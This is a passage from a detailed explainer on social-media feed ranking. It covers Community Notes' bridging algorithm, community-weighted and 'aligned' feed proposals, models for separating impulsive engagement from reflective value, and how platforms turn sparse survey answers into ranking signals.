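X already uses bridging on a large scale in Community Notes, which lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and a note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The system selects notes but does not order the feed, so it is only a partial test of the proposal. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States after announcing in January 2025 that it would stop working with professional fact-checkers there.

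When the programme began in 2021, a note appeared if at least 84% of raters marked it helpful. Volunteers tended to approve notes from their own side, which made the majority rule easy for a partisan group to dominate. On February 28, 2022, the platform replaced it with a model that can be written in simplified form as

Predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

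The model estimates all these quantities from past ratings. It infers positions from patterns of agreement, not from declared politics, but the positions often resemble a political spectrum. The last term raises the predicted rating when a rater and a note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

Suppose all 80 raters from one side approve of a note, but only 4 of the 20 from the other side do. The note has 84% approval, just enough under the old rule. If the model places the two sides at +1 and −1, it attributes part of this support to the raters' positions and predicts only 60% approval from someone in the middle. The platform then uses only the helpfulness term, with a threshold of 0.40, to decide whether the note appears.

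In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied whether the change also affected how volunteers behaved. They compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 English-language notes and 4,367 contributors. Contributors and notes became less sharply divided into two camps. A separate analysis of who rated whom found the same tendency. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

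Volunteers also became harsher, with negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest the reward system may explain this. New contributors had to rate notes in line with the eventual consensus before they could write their own, and it is easier to point out a flaw in a note than to check that its sources support it. If they are right, people rejected more notes overall but less along party lines.

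The evidence that notes improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators rated 160 notes, giving an average score of 28.8 to notes from after the switch and 15.5 to notes from before it. With so few notes, the difference was not statistically significant. The study was also observational, and the programme was growing at the time. But the main results held for volunteers who took part in both periods, and a banner had told contributors about the new rule, so it is reasonable to think the rule changed some people's behaviour.

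Requiring agreement keeps most notes from appearing. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites earlier research which found that only about 10% of notes are published. It also cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. This is the problem of post E in practice, although some of those notes may have lacked raters rather than support from both sides. Bertani and colleagues found that a smaller share of notes received a verdict under bridging than under the majority rule, so the stricter rule is probably part of the reason so few notes appear.

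Agreement also takes time. Published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about 6 hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving every 6 hours, about 95% of all reposts would come before the note. According to Stewart and colleagues, X has since introduced versions of the algorithm that make it easier for notes to appear in newer regions and smaller language communities. A platform can adjust how much agreement it requires.

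This trade-off would be milder for a feed. A failed note leaves a false post uncorrected, but if a feed ranks one good post lower, another can take its place. The danger is that nearly every post about a contested subject scores badly for bridging, so the subject goes largely missing from the feed. Weyl and colleagues include balancing partly to fill such gaps.

### Labels and the feed formula

Every post in the proposed feed would carry at least one mark of social provenance, a label that shows in which of the user's communities the post is bridging or balancing. A bridging post might be labeled "Americans agree on this", and a divisive one "Americans are debating this", with a link to the other side's leading posts and a summary of the arguments. The same post can have different labels for different communities, so an American Republican might see that Republicans agree on a post but Americans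 as a whole are divided.

To produce these labels, the platform needs data on what people reject as well as what they like. It could add a thumbs-down button or train models to detect signs of outrage in comments and viewing patterns.

Each post then receives a score in each community:

ψ = ι × max(β, δ)

Here ι is how much interest the community shows in the post, β is the bridging score, and δ is how typical the post is of one side. "Max" takes the larger of the two numbers, so a post can do well either by winning agreement or by strongly representing one side.

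Under this formula, Post B, the scornful attack on a political party from the earlier example, could score very well. The user's own party agrees with it, so its β is high there, and it is typical of one side in national politics, so its δ is high in the country as a whole. The formula does not distinguish a scornful statement of one side's view from a civil one. It also has no term that ensures the user sees the other side's best reply, although the platform is supposed to find such replies and link to them. The proposal thus relies on labels and links to limit the harm from divisive posts. Penalizing hostility, as Milli and colleagues did in their simulated feed, would require another term.

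The system also still uses engagement. The platform measures ι from how people interact with posts, and ι multiplies the whole score, so a post that nobody engages with scores zero however well it bridges.

To build one person's feed, the platform combines the scores from all their communities:

Share of attention = [λₚψₚ + Σ(d × λ × ψ)] ÷ the same total for all available posts

In the sum, d is how devoted the person is to a community relative to their other communities, λ is the weight the community has bought, and ψ is the post's score there. The term λₚψₚ applies the same kind of weight and score to the individual, treating their communities as subgroups. A religious conservative who also belongs to progressive political groups might see posts that both their religious and political communities accept, or posts that help explain the tension between them. People equally devoted to a community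 would see its posts with similar prominence, so the labels would describe something members share.

Suppose Ana gives half of her devotion to her town and half to her trade union. The example leaves out her personal term and assumes only two posts are available.

| | Score in the town | Score in the union | Share with equal weights | Share after the union triples its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
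| Post about a bus route | 0.6 | 0.2 | 53% | 39% |
| Post about pay talks | 0.1 | 0.6 | 47% | 61% |

With equal weights of 1, the bus post totals 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the post about pay talks totals 0.35. When the union raises its weight to 3, the totals become 0.60 and 0.95, so the post about pay talks moves above the bus post in Ana's feed even though her interests have not changed.

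She could restore the original shares by setting her devotion to three quarters for the town and one quarter for the union. Weyl and colleagues want users to have this control, but they also expect the platform to adjust devotion based on how much people engage with each community's posts. If Ana clicks on the extra union posts because they are at the top, the platform may treat her as more devoted to the union.

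### Paying for weight

Communities and individuals would pay for a higher λ through subscriptions, and the charge would depend on how often the platform shows the posts they support. The money would go to the platform and the people who made the posts. Anyone who doesn't want to pay could accept advertising instead. Individuals would consent to personalised advertisements, while a community's administrator would choose which ones fit the group. Advertisers could also pay administrators to make the advertisers' posts more prominent.

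Selling weight favours people with money. Ana's attention is limited, so one of her communities can gain weight only at the expense of the others. A union with large reserves could crowd out a tenants' association that means just as much to her. People and groups that cannot pay could still gain weight by accepting advertisements, but that would take up their members' time, while richer groups could simply buy the same influence.

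A community can pay to raise its weight only in its own members' feeds, and doing so promotes posts that score well among those members rather than posts its administrator picks. In the example, each member can also reduce their devotion. These limits would prevent the crudest kind of bought influence, but they would not help much if users rarely changed their settings. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that only a small minority use the more demanding controls on current platforms.

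Their main answer to inequality is to subsidise new or underserved communities. They compare this to how operating system makers support software developers in the hope that good applications will attract customers. The platform might provide tools for collective decisions, help setting up a legal organisation, or somewhere to keep shared funds. A community that grew strong enough could then become a paying customer.

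But this gives the platform a reason to support communities that are likely to have money later. A new network of start-up founders would be a better investment than a group of refugees who may stay poor for years. If the aim is fairness, someone would have to fund the refugees' weight without expecting a return, and the proposal does not specify who would.

Besides money, creators earn standing, or reputation, in a community when their posts score highly there. They can spend this standing to give their next post some initial prominence. Without this boost, a new post would have no audience, and the platform would have no reactions from which to score it. This makes things harder for newcomers, who begin with little or no standing. Weyl and colleagues suggest giving some standing to people who can prove who they are or that they belong to the community, redistributing some from established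 creators, and deliberately showing some posts whose appeal is still unknown.

### Trying it on a political platform

The proposal describes versions for work platforms such as LinkedIn, entertainment platforms such as TikTok, and political platforms such as X, Threads and Bluesky. Political platforms fit its concerns most closely, but LinkedIn and GitHub would be easier to start with, because users there list their employers, and organisations already pay for services. The paper discloses that Microsoft, which employs Weyl, owns both.

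A company running a political platform would first identify a few communities from existing data. It would then run experiments in which some users see labels, or posts ranked for bridging and balancing, and others do not. The experiments would succeed if people became better at judging what the other side thinks and the network became less divided into separate groups. The company could then show the results to organisations that represent clear communities, such as churches or public broadcasters, and ask them to pay to promote this content to their members. Users who joined the pilot might receive discounts or extra services.

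Some of the people involved have an interest in seeing such ideas adopted. Time reports that the Project Liberty Institute, where Tang is a senior fellow, is investing in the network of services around Bluesky.

Weyl and colleagues say they do not know whether communities would pay, or whether software can identify communities accurately enough. They also warn that stronger communities may do harm. They cite research on Germany before 1933, which found that the Nazi party tended to consolidate power faster in regions where people had closer ties and cooperated more (higher "social capital"). Bridging inside one community can make it more united against everyone else. The design relies on overlapping memberships to prevent this, but people whose religious, local, work and political communities have mostly the same members may share few memberships with outsiders.

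### A feed that people would endorse later

In a rough research note dated January 29, 2026, the research organisation Forethought sketches five kinds of AI tool that would help individuals make decisions they endorse. One of them, the "aligned recommender system", is for feeds. It would gather posts from several platforms, articles the user has saved and other content, paying for access where necessary.

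The system would build a model of the user's preferences from several kinds of evidence:

- ratings that the user gives a few days after seeing a post, for whether it was worthwhile
- what the user is naturally drawn to
- which posts led to other things the user found worthwhile, and which led to things that felt empty
- times when the user would have preferred to do something else, such as sleep or go for a walk
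- occasional interviews that encourage the user to reflect more deeply

Users could also say in their own words what they want at that moment, such as "I need something light but not mindless". If users allow it, the system might recognise their mood and daily patterns, and learn when not to bother them with questions.

Forethought combines these signals because each one could mislead the system on its own. A system that followed only natural attraction would be close to engagement-based ranking. One that followed only later ratings might fill the feed with admirable articles that users don't feel like opening after work. Interviews can help interpret both signals, for example by showing that a user values a comedian's videos but not the arguments in the comments. The sketch has no formula for combining the signals, though, so a designer would still have to decide how much weight to give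 a click relative to a poor rating three days later.

Later ratings are the closest of these signals to endorsements, but they are hard to collect. If a user sees 300 posts a day and later rates two of them, the system has ratings for fewer than 1% of the posts. People may also struggle to judge afterwards what was useful to them, or to know what they want from a feed.

The sketch also identifies a chicken-and-egg problem, in which a good system needs plenty of data about long-term preferences, but only a good system may be able to get it. This could happen because people have little reason to spend time rating posts for a system that does not yet serve them well. It could also happen because people can only rate what they have seen. If the current feed never shows them a thoughtful article on farming, they cannot report being glad they read it.

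Forethought's response is to rely on a small amount of good data. Developers could use occasional in-depth interviews to train models that predict endorsement from more easily collected data. They could also make ratings more fun, or start with people who are so unhappy with their current feeds that they will put up with a clumsy product. Starting with these users seems sensible, but a model that learned from people who want to escape social media might predict badly for people who mostly enjoy it.

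Even a perfect prediction of what a user would endorse would not account for the effects on other people. Forethought says that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but thinks it is generally better if people make decisions that are better by their own lights. That may be true of decisions about sleep or study, but there is already evidence of a conflict for political posts, because Milli and colleagues' participants wanted to see many of the attacks on their opponents. Waiting a few days before asking might change some of those answers, but people can calmly endorse reading posts that make them despise their neighbours.

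### Comparing the two proposals

| | Weyl and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count? | Communities and individuals | The individual user |
| How do people express them? | Reactions, memberships and devotion settings, plus weight bought by subscription | Later ratings, interviews and requests, alongside behaviour |
| Who pays? | Communities, individuals and advertisers | Not settled, but possibly users through subscriptions |
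| What could be lost? | Unpopular truths and the wishes of people who cannot pay | The interests of people affected by what the user reads |

The proposals differ most clearly when a user wants less of something their community values. Suppose Ana is tired of news about her union. Under Forethought's sketch, she could say so or rate the posts poorly, and the system should show her fewer of them. Under the community proposal, she could lower her devotion, but the union could respond by raising its weight. Weyl and colleagues would accept some of this pressure, because a union whose members never see the same news may struggle to act together.

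The two proposals also disagree about what a preference is. Forethought treats it as an individual judgement that becomes more reliable with time and reflection. Weyl and colleagues think people form beliefs partly by seeing what their communities believe, so a label such as "Americans agree on this" can change what a user thinks. The label may correct a false impression of other people's views, but the user may also feel pressure to conform. If the user later endorses the post, they might be reporting their own judgement or the one the label attributed to other people.

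The proposals' funding plans leave different people out. The community proposal lets an organisation pay for members who could not afford a subscription, which helps only people who belong to an organisation with funds. Forethought wants to start with people who have a strong need for a better feed, some of whom would pay for it themselves. Everyone else would keep an ad-funded feed unless competition led the large platforms to change.

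Some features of the two designs could work together. A platform could measure a community's interest in a post by later ratings instead of clicks, so that ι reflected what members were glad to have seen. It could also let users ask for posts that bridge, like the user in one of Forethought's sample requests who wants to "connect with people who see things differently".

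## When can what people want be inferred from what they do?

Few people will rate a post days after seeing it, but platforms constantly record clicks and viewing time. If a platform could infer what its users value from this record, it would hardly need to ask them. Whether it can do so depends on why people keep watching.

Suppose a user opens an app, watches one video, and then continues purely on impulse. In a feed of useful tips, each video is worth +2 to the user on reflection and leads to another with probability 0.2. In a feed of gossip, each video is worth −1, because the user would rather have done something else, and leads to another with probability 0.8. The expected number of videos watched is 1 ÷ (1 − probability of continuing).

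| | Value per video | Probability of continuing | Expected videos | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tips | +2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | **+2.5** |
| Gossip | −1 | 0.8 | **5** | −5 |

A platform that ranks by viewing would choose the gossip, which gets four times as many views. More viewing data would not correct the mistake. A million sessions would let the platform estimate the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 very precisely, but would provide no information about the values of +2 and −1.

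### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a fuller model of this problem. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading what they want.

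Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After an item, the impulsive self may carry the user straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay, taking into account the risk of getting hooked later. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model has four main quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
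- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self continue.

In the first part of a session, the reflective self is still interested. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second part, the user has had enough but stays on impulse for another p/(1 − p) items on average, gaining nothing and losing W each time. Adding the two parts gives

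Items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective self does not open the app. A user with this much foresight would therefore avoid the gossip feed in the first example. The feed's users would have to be people who misjudge how the session will go, or who arrive through a link without having decided to visit.

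The next table uses invented feeds with v = 3 and W = 1.

| | p | q | Items per session | Value per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish feed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Feed that stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Extremely moreish feed | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The second and third feeds both produce sessions of five items, although one is worth ten times as much to the user. If the platform raised only moreishness, sessions would grow longer until p reached 0.8, where the user's value falls to zero. Past that point, the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness can change, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

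### When more engagement means less value

The platform chooses from many kinds of content, which differ in moreishness, span and value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it must be more moreish, have a longer span but a lower value per item, or both.

The second case involves no loss of self-control. Suppose a user wants to repair a tap and W is again 1. One clear video worth 5 solves the problem, for a net value of 4. A series of videos worth 1.5 each, with a span of 0.8, lasts five videos on average and has a net value of 2.5. The user sensibly keeps watching the series because each part helps a little, and the platform gets five times the engagement.

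Engagement is a good guide to what people want when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, item values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed holds people for two items, the theorem implies that maximising engagement lowers the user's value by at most about 0.74, from around 4. Moreishness can also rise with value, as with a science series that is both gripping and informative. More engagement then helps the user up to a point and harms them beyond it.

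The platform cannot tell from session length which of these situations it is in, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. It could ask people how long they wanted to stay. Users of the more moreish feed in the table would say two items on average, but they watched five. It could also insert a suggested break, which gives the reflective self a chance to decide. If many users leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there. The platform could also check whether fewer people choose to visit as sessions get longer.

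Tests like these still depend on assumptions about what a break or an autoplay feature does to people. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the designer can conclude that gossip is more moreish only by assuming that autoplay works by letting people keep watching without reflecting on whether they want to.

The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is easy to accept for someone who regrets scrolling until two in the morning, but harder for someone who plans to spend every evening on lectures, watches comedy instead and feels better for it. Behavioural data cannot show which self the platform should serve.

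### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan later wrote about inferring mental states from behaviour in *The inversion problem* (2024), with Jens Ludwig. Computer scientists study a similar task called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's goals from its actions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) calls that task famously underspecified, meaning that the available data do not determine a single answer. The two five-item sessions above are a small example of this.

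Researchers have recently tried to narrow the possibilities. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which cites the 2024 article, is about inferring users' motivations from unstructured interactions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that include limits on human attention. In one model, getting information takes mental effort, and the researcher tests whether people's choices would make sense for someone with consistent goals who had to make that effort. This rules out some explanations, but only if people go wrong in the way the researcher assumed. Two methods designed for recommender systems rely on different assumptions, one about a button and the other about time.

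### Anchoring value to one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and tie it to one explicit signal they trust, called an anchor. They tried this on Twitter's algorithmic notifications, such as "Users A, B and C liked this post". Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed nobody presses it on a notification they value.

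The anchor makes it possible to judge other actions. In the simplest case,

P(valued | action) = 1 − (press rate after the action ÷ press rate on unvalued notifications)

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 1% of those they opened, half of the opened notifications must have been unwanted, so opening one implies a 50% chance of value. If they press it on only 0.2% of those they reposted, a repost implies a 90% chance. (These rates are invented.)

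The full method uses a diagram of which actions lead to which and makes three assumptions about the anchor, which here is the button. The button must carry information about value whatever else the user did. Pressing it must not lead to any other actions in the diagram. And a press must mean the same thing whether or not the user opened the notification first.

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The estimated probability of value was 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply. The model also captured differences that a simple weighted sum would not. A long stay in the app implied a 0.91 chance of value if the user had entered through the notification, but only 0.64 if they had clicked on it while already in the app.

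These results depended heavily on the diagram. In an earlier version, a click implied only a 0.32 chance of value, below the starting assumption of 0.5. People often clicked to find out what a notification was about before pressing "See less often", so clicks looked like a sign of dislike. Adding a link from clicks to the button solved this. But the researchers judged the diagram partly by whether its results looked reasonable, so those results are weaker evidence that the method works.

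The method also requires an estimate of how often people click on or open notifications they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with ones the algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this approach heuristic and warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, its notifications would get more clicks even if they were no more valuable.

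They proposed checking the estimates against surveys but didn't do it. The high estimate for replies is worth checking this way, because Epstein and colleagues later found that people on X often replied to posts whose values they did not share. The two studies covered different parts of the service in different years, so they don't directly contradict each other.

A more basic limit is that "value" here means whatever the anchor captures. The "See less often" button is good at identifying annoying notifications. It is less likely to identify videos that hook users, who may never stop to press it, or attacks on political opponents that users enjoy. Likes are an imperfect anchor too. The researchers point out that people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

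### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the idea that impulse may bring someone back within hours, while a useful visit keeps bringing them back for longer. They model visits as a Hawkes process, a type of point process (a random sequence of events in time) in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In plain form,

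Visit rate now = base rate + the sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

where t is the time since a past visit. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of usefulness. Each α is the number of extra visits that the past visit triggers on average, and it depends on how well the content matched the user's impulsive or considered tastes. Each β is the speed at which the effect fades. The main assumption is that impulse fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

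The researchers set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1 in most of their simulations. If time is measured in days, a purely impulsive session and a purely useful one, each with an α of 0.5, would raise the visit rate as follows.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after an impulsive session | Extra visits per day after a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 hours | 0.27 | 0.30 |
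| 1 day | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2 days | less than 0.01 | 0.07 |

Both sessions trigger half an extra visit on average, so we could not distinguish them by counting visits alone. The method relies on when people come back. It therefore differs from optimising retention, which a platform could raise by making every session so moreish that people kept coming back on impulse alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data would reveal both sets of tastes. One assumption is that the timing of a user's past visits does not affect what the user sees. A feed like X's, which starts by looking up a user's recent engagements, would probably violate this assumption. Users must also see varied content, because a platform that shows someone only gossip cannot learn how they respond to anything else.

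The researchers tested the method only on data they had generated from the model itself. In those tests, it recovered the hidden tastes and chose items with the highest possible usefulness. When impulsive and considered tastes conflicted even slightly, engagement-based ranking achieved only about half as much usefulness. This shows that the calculation works when the model is true, but it isn't evidence that real users behave like the model.

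The amount of data the method needs is another obstacle. One test in the published version of *System-2 Recommenders* used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests pooling data from similar users, which would make the method more practical but less personal.

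The method fails when impulse and usefulness fade at the same speed, and the errors in the estimated tastes were then very high. A person with a compulsive habit may return every day for years, and the model could wrongly count those visits as a considered choice. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately leave long-term addiction out of the model. They expect that, across many users, return visits are a better guide to what people want than engagement, and cite evidence that satisfaction and long-term retention tend to go together.

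Fewer visits can also be misleading. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a model in which people visit more often when content is good enough, but lose interest if they consume too much of it. Someone who comes back less may therefore be tired of a feed they value.

### Combining choices with ratings

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes a more recent method that uses people's ratings as well as their behaviour. It gives each item an enrichment value and a temptation value. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. Comparing a user's ratings with their choices can therefore help separate enrichment from temptation.

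In the invented example below, enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in choices and 0.8 in ratings, and temptation has the remaining weight.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | **7.6** |
| Popular science show | 7 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Reality show | 4 | 8 | **6.8** | 4.8 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

A platform that followed choices would recommend the reality show, which gives the user an enrichment of 4. One that followed ratings would recommend the documentary, but the user would scroll in another app instead and get an enrichment of 1. The best single recommendation is the science show, which is just tempting enough for the user to choose it over scrolling. If the platform also offered the reality show, the user would pick that instead. For a student who should be revising for an exam, it may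 be best to recommend nothing.

One of the researchers once ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. The wish to see the film was apparently sincere, but it poorly predicted what would suit an ordinary evening.

The method did better than systems that followed only choices or only enrichment, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a real dataset of film ratings. Anwar and colleagues think it suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it and so have little chance to decline it. The method also needs feedback about what people do outside the platform, which most platforms would find hard to get.

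### What behaviour can show on its own

The strongest argument for inferring what people want from their behaviour is the amount of data it provides. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce far less data than observation, and expect this to remain true. A platform that ignored behaviour would have almost no information about most combinations of user and post.

Some behaviour also takes effort to fake. Anyone can claim in a second to enjoy long articles, but reading one takes twenty minutes. This is true of only some kinds of engagement, since a like takes no more effort than a survey answer. Even if someone really does read for twenty minutes, that shows only that the article held their attention, which moreish content can also do.

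Behaviour may also be a better guide to what people want when they answer questions as they think they should, and the DVD story shows that even a sincere answer can be a poor predictor of what someone will do. Milli and colleagues raise a related objection to all of these methods in the paper on their Twitter audit. The methods assume that feeds exploit people's automatic biases, but an algorithm that promotes emotional posts might be giving people what they would have chosen deliberately if they could pick individual posts. Their survey partly supports this objection, since users rejected the algorithm's choices mainly when the posts were political.

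How much a platform has to ask users therefore depends on what it wants to infer. Behaviour is enough to predict what someone will do next, and it is a reasonable way to choose between two gardening videos that are similarly long, tempting and alike in style. But unless the platform makes a strong assumption, such as the one about fading impulses, it needs an explicit signal to choose between gardening and gossip or to decide whether a longer session was better. That signal has to come from a moment when the user is free to reflect. Asking what the user would have done instead is especially useful, because clicks inside an app don't directly record the alternatives outside it.

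The platform would not have to ask users about every post. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement and satisfaction rise together. If the two rise together for gardening videos, the platform can keep ranking those videos by behaviour and use most of its survey questions to ask about gossip.

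## How are a few survey answers turned into a ranking for everyone?

Platforms get very few survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports that a questionnaire appears in about 0.5% of video views and that users respond to fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. A ranking function needs a number for every candidate post, so a platform that wants to use stated preferences has to predict nearly all of them.

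The method is now fairly standard. The platform picks views of posts at random, asks the user one question, and corrects for differences between the people who answer and everyone else. It then trains a preference model to predict the answer for any user and post, checks that the predicted probabilities are realistic, and adds the prediction to the ranking function. YouTube used this method early on, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and others in which it predicted survey responses with a neural network and used the predictions in ranking. By the time of Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, five of the seven platforms present were using surveys about individual items.

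### Choosing the views and the question

Random sampling matters because people who volunteer feedback are unusual. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta) describes a survey placed at random across video recommendations, whether the user had watched, liked or skipped the video. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out the videos they swiped away immediately. A model trained on those answers has to predict reactions to the most unwelcome videos from answers about videos that people were willing to watch for a while.

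Even a random sample of what people view covers only what the feed already shows them. For anything else, the model must rely on answers from similar people.

The companies ask about quite different things.

| Company | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Satisfied, dissatisfied, uncertain |
| TikTok | Whether the user liked a recent video | Like, neither, don't like |
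| Meta ("Interest Matching") | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Five, from "not at all" to "a great deal" |
| Meta ("Worth Your Time") | "Was this video worth your time?" | Five, from "not at all" to "completely" |
| Meta ("Retentive Relevance") | How likely the user is to return "to view more posts like this" | Five, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |

The model learns to predict answers to whichever survey question the company picks. If the company asks people whether a post matches their interests, no later step can turn their answers into a measure of whether they found the post valuable. A rant about a football transfer, for example, can match someone's interests perfectly and still waste their time.

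### Correcting for who answers

Some users answer surveys far more readily than others, and they may also like different videos. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe TikTok's remedy, which is to weight each answer by

Weight = 1 ÷ P(the user answers, once the survey appears)

So a respondent who had a one in ten chance of answering represents ten people like them. In the invented example below, heavy users answer more often and are easier to please.

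| | Heavy users | Light users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who answer | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Answers | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| "I like it" | 160 (80%) | 32 (40%) | 192 (**69%**) |
| Weight per answer | 10 | 100 | |
| Weighted "I like it" | 1,600 | 3,200 | 4,800 (**48%**) |

Most surveys went to light users, but most answers came from heavy ones. Without weighting to correct for this, the platform would estimate that people liked 69% of the videos, instead of 48%. A platform that also surveys some groups more often than others has to divide each answer's weight by the probability that the user was asked.

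The platform doesn't know the probability that a person will answer, so it estimates it with another model. TikTok trains one on every survey it has shown, whether or not the user replied. One of the most useful inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated the probability from users' age, region, activity and time on the platform, then checked that the weighted sample was within 0.1 standard deviations of balance on each characteristic.

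The correction reduces precision. In the example, each light user's answer counts ten times as much as a heavy user's, so a few odd replies can move the total. The 280 weighted answers are about as informative as 122 equally weighted ones. Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed extreme probabilities to limit this problem.

Weighting also depends on light users who answer being similar to light users who don't, which the platform cannot check from the answers alone. Suppose that the light users who reply are mainly annoyed ones, and that 60% of those who don't reply liked their video. The true figure for all 10,000 views would then be about 64%. The uncorrected estimate would be five points too high, and the corrected one sixteen points too low. Weighting corrects for differences the platform has measured, but it can increase the error if the people who answer differ from those who don't in a way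 the platform hasn't measured.

### Predicting the missing answers

The models that predict answers can be simple. Bakhshi and colleagues used logistic regression:

P(positive answer) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the user and the video, w holds a weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. "Likely" and "very likely" counted as positive, and the two "unlikely" answers counted as negative. Neutral answers were left out because including them made the model worse at separating positive answers from negative ones.

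Many of the inputs are the platform's existing predictions of engagement, so much of the survey answers' effect is to change how the platform interprets behaviour. If videos with a high predicted viewing time but few predicted shares tend to get poor answers, the model will give lower scores to other videos with the same pattern. The "See less often" button had a similar role in the method of Milli, Belli and Hardt, but a survey also reaches people who would never press a button. However, two videos with the same inputs get the same prediction, even if one is accurate and the other is a fraud. More survey answers won't help the model distinguish between them unless the company also gives it information about their content.

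Kuaishou's engineers had a different concern, that when a network learns from behaviour and surveys together, the far more numerous clicks can outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues gave the answers a small set of separate parameters using LoRA, a technique that adjusts a large network by training a compact addition to it. The main network can use what this addition has learned, but training on clicks does not alter the addition. The survey branch can likewise use what the main network has learned without altering it. Li and colleagues also included a training step, adapted from a method for fitting language models to human preferences, that pushes the main network towards the order that users' answers imply. When they removed parts of the design one at a time, removing the addition hurt performance the most.

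Kuaishou still ranks by the main network's score. Its engineers set the balance between behaviour and survey answers during training, by choosing how heavily to count each kind of error. TikTok keeps the survey predictions separate until the end, where a company can change their influence by adjusting a weight.

### From a probability to a place in the feed

TikTok multiplies each survey prediction by a weight and adds the result to the scores for likes, follows and other actions, in the same kind of sum that X uses. The model has a separate output for each answer of interest. For the satisfaction survey, it predicts the answer "I don't like it", so that prediction would need a negative weight to be useful. TikTok also asks whether videos are appropriate for the platform and, if not, why. Each reason, such as sexual or hateful content, has its own output.

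When a platform adds the predicted probability of a positive survey answer to other numbers in a video's score, the size of the probability matters, as well as whether the predictions put videos in the right order. A model is calibrated if users give a positive answer to about 70% of the videos for which it predicts a probability of 0.7. If they did so for only 50%, the survey term would raise those videos' scores more than the designers intended.

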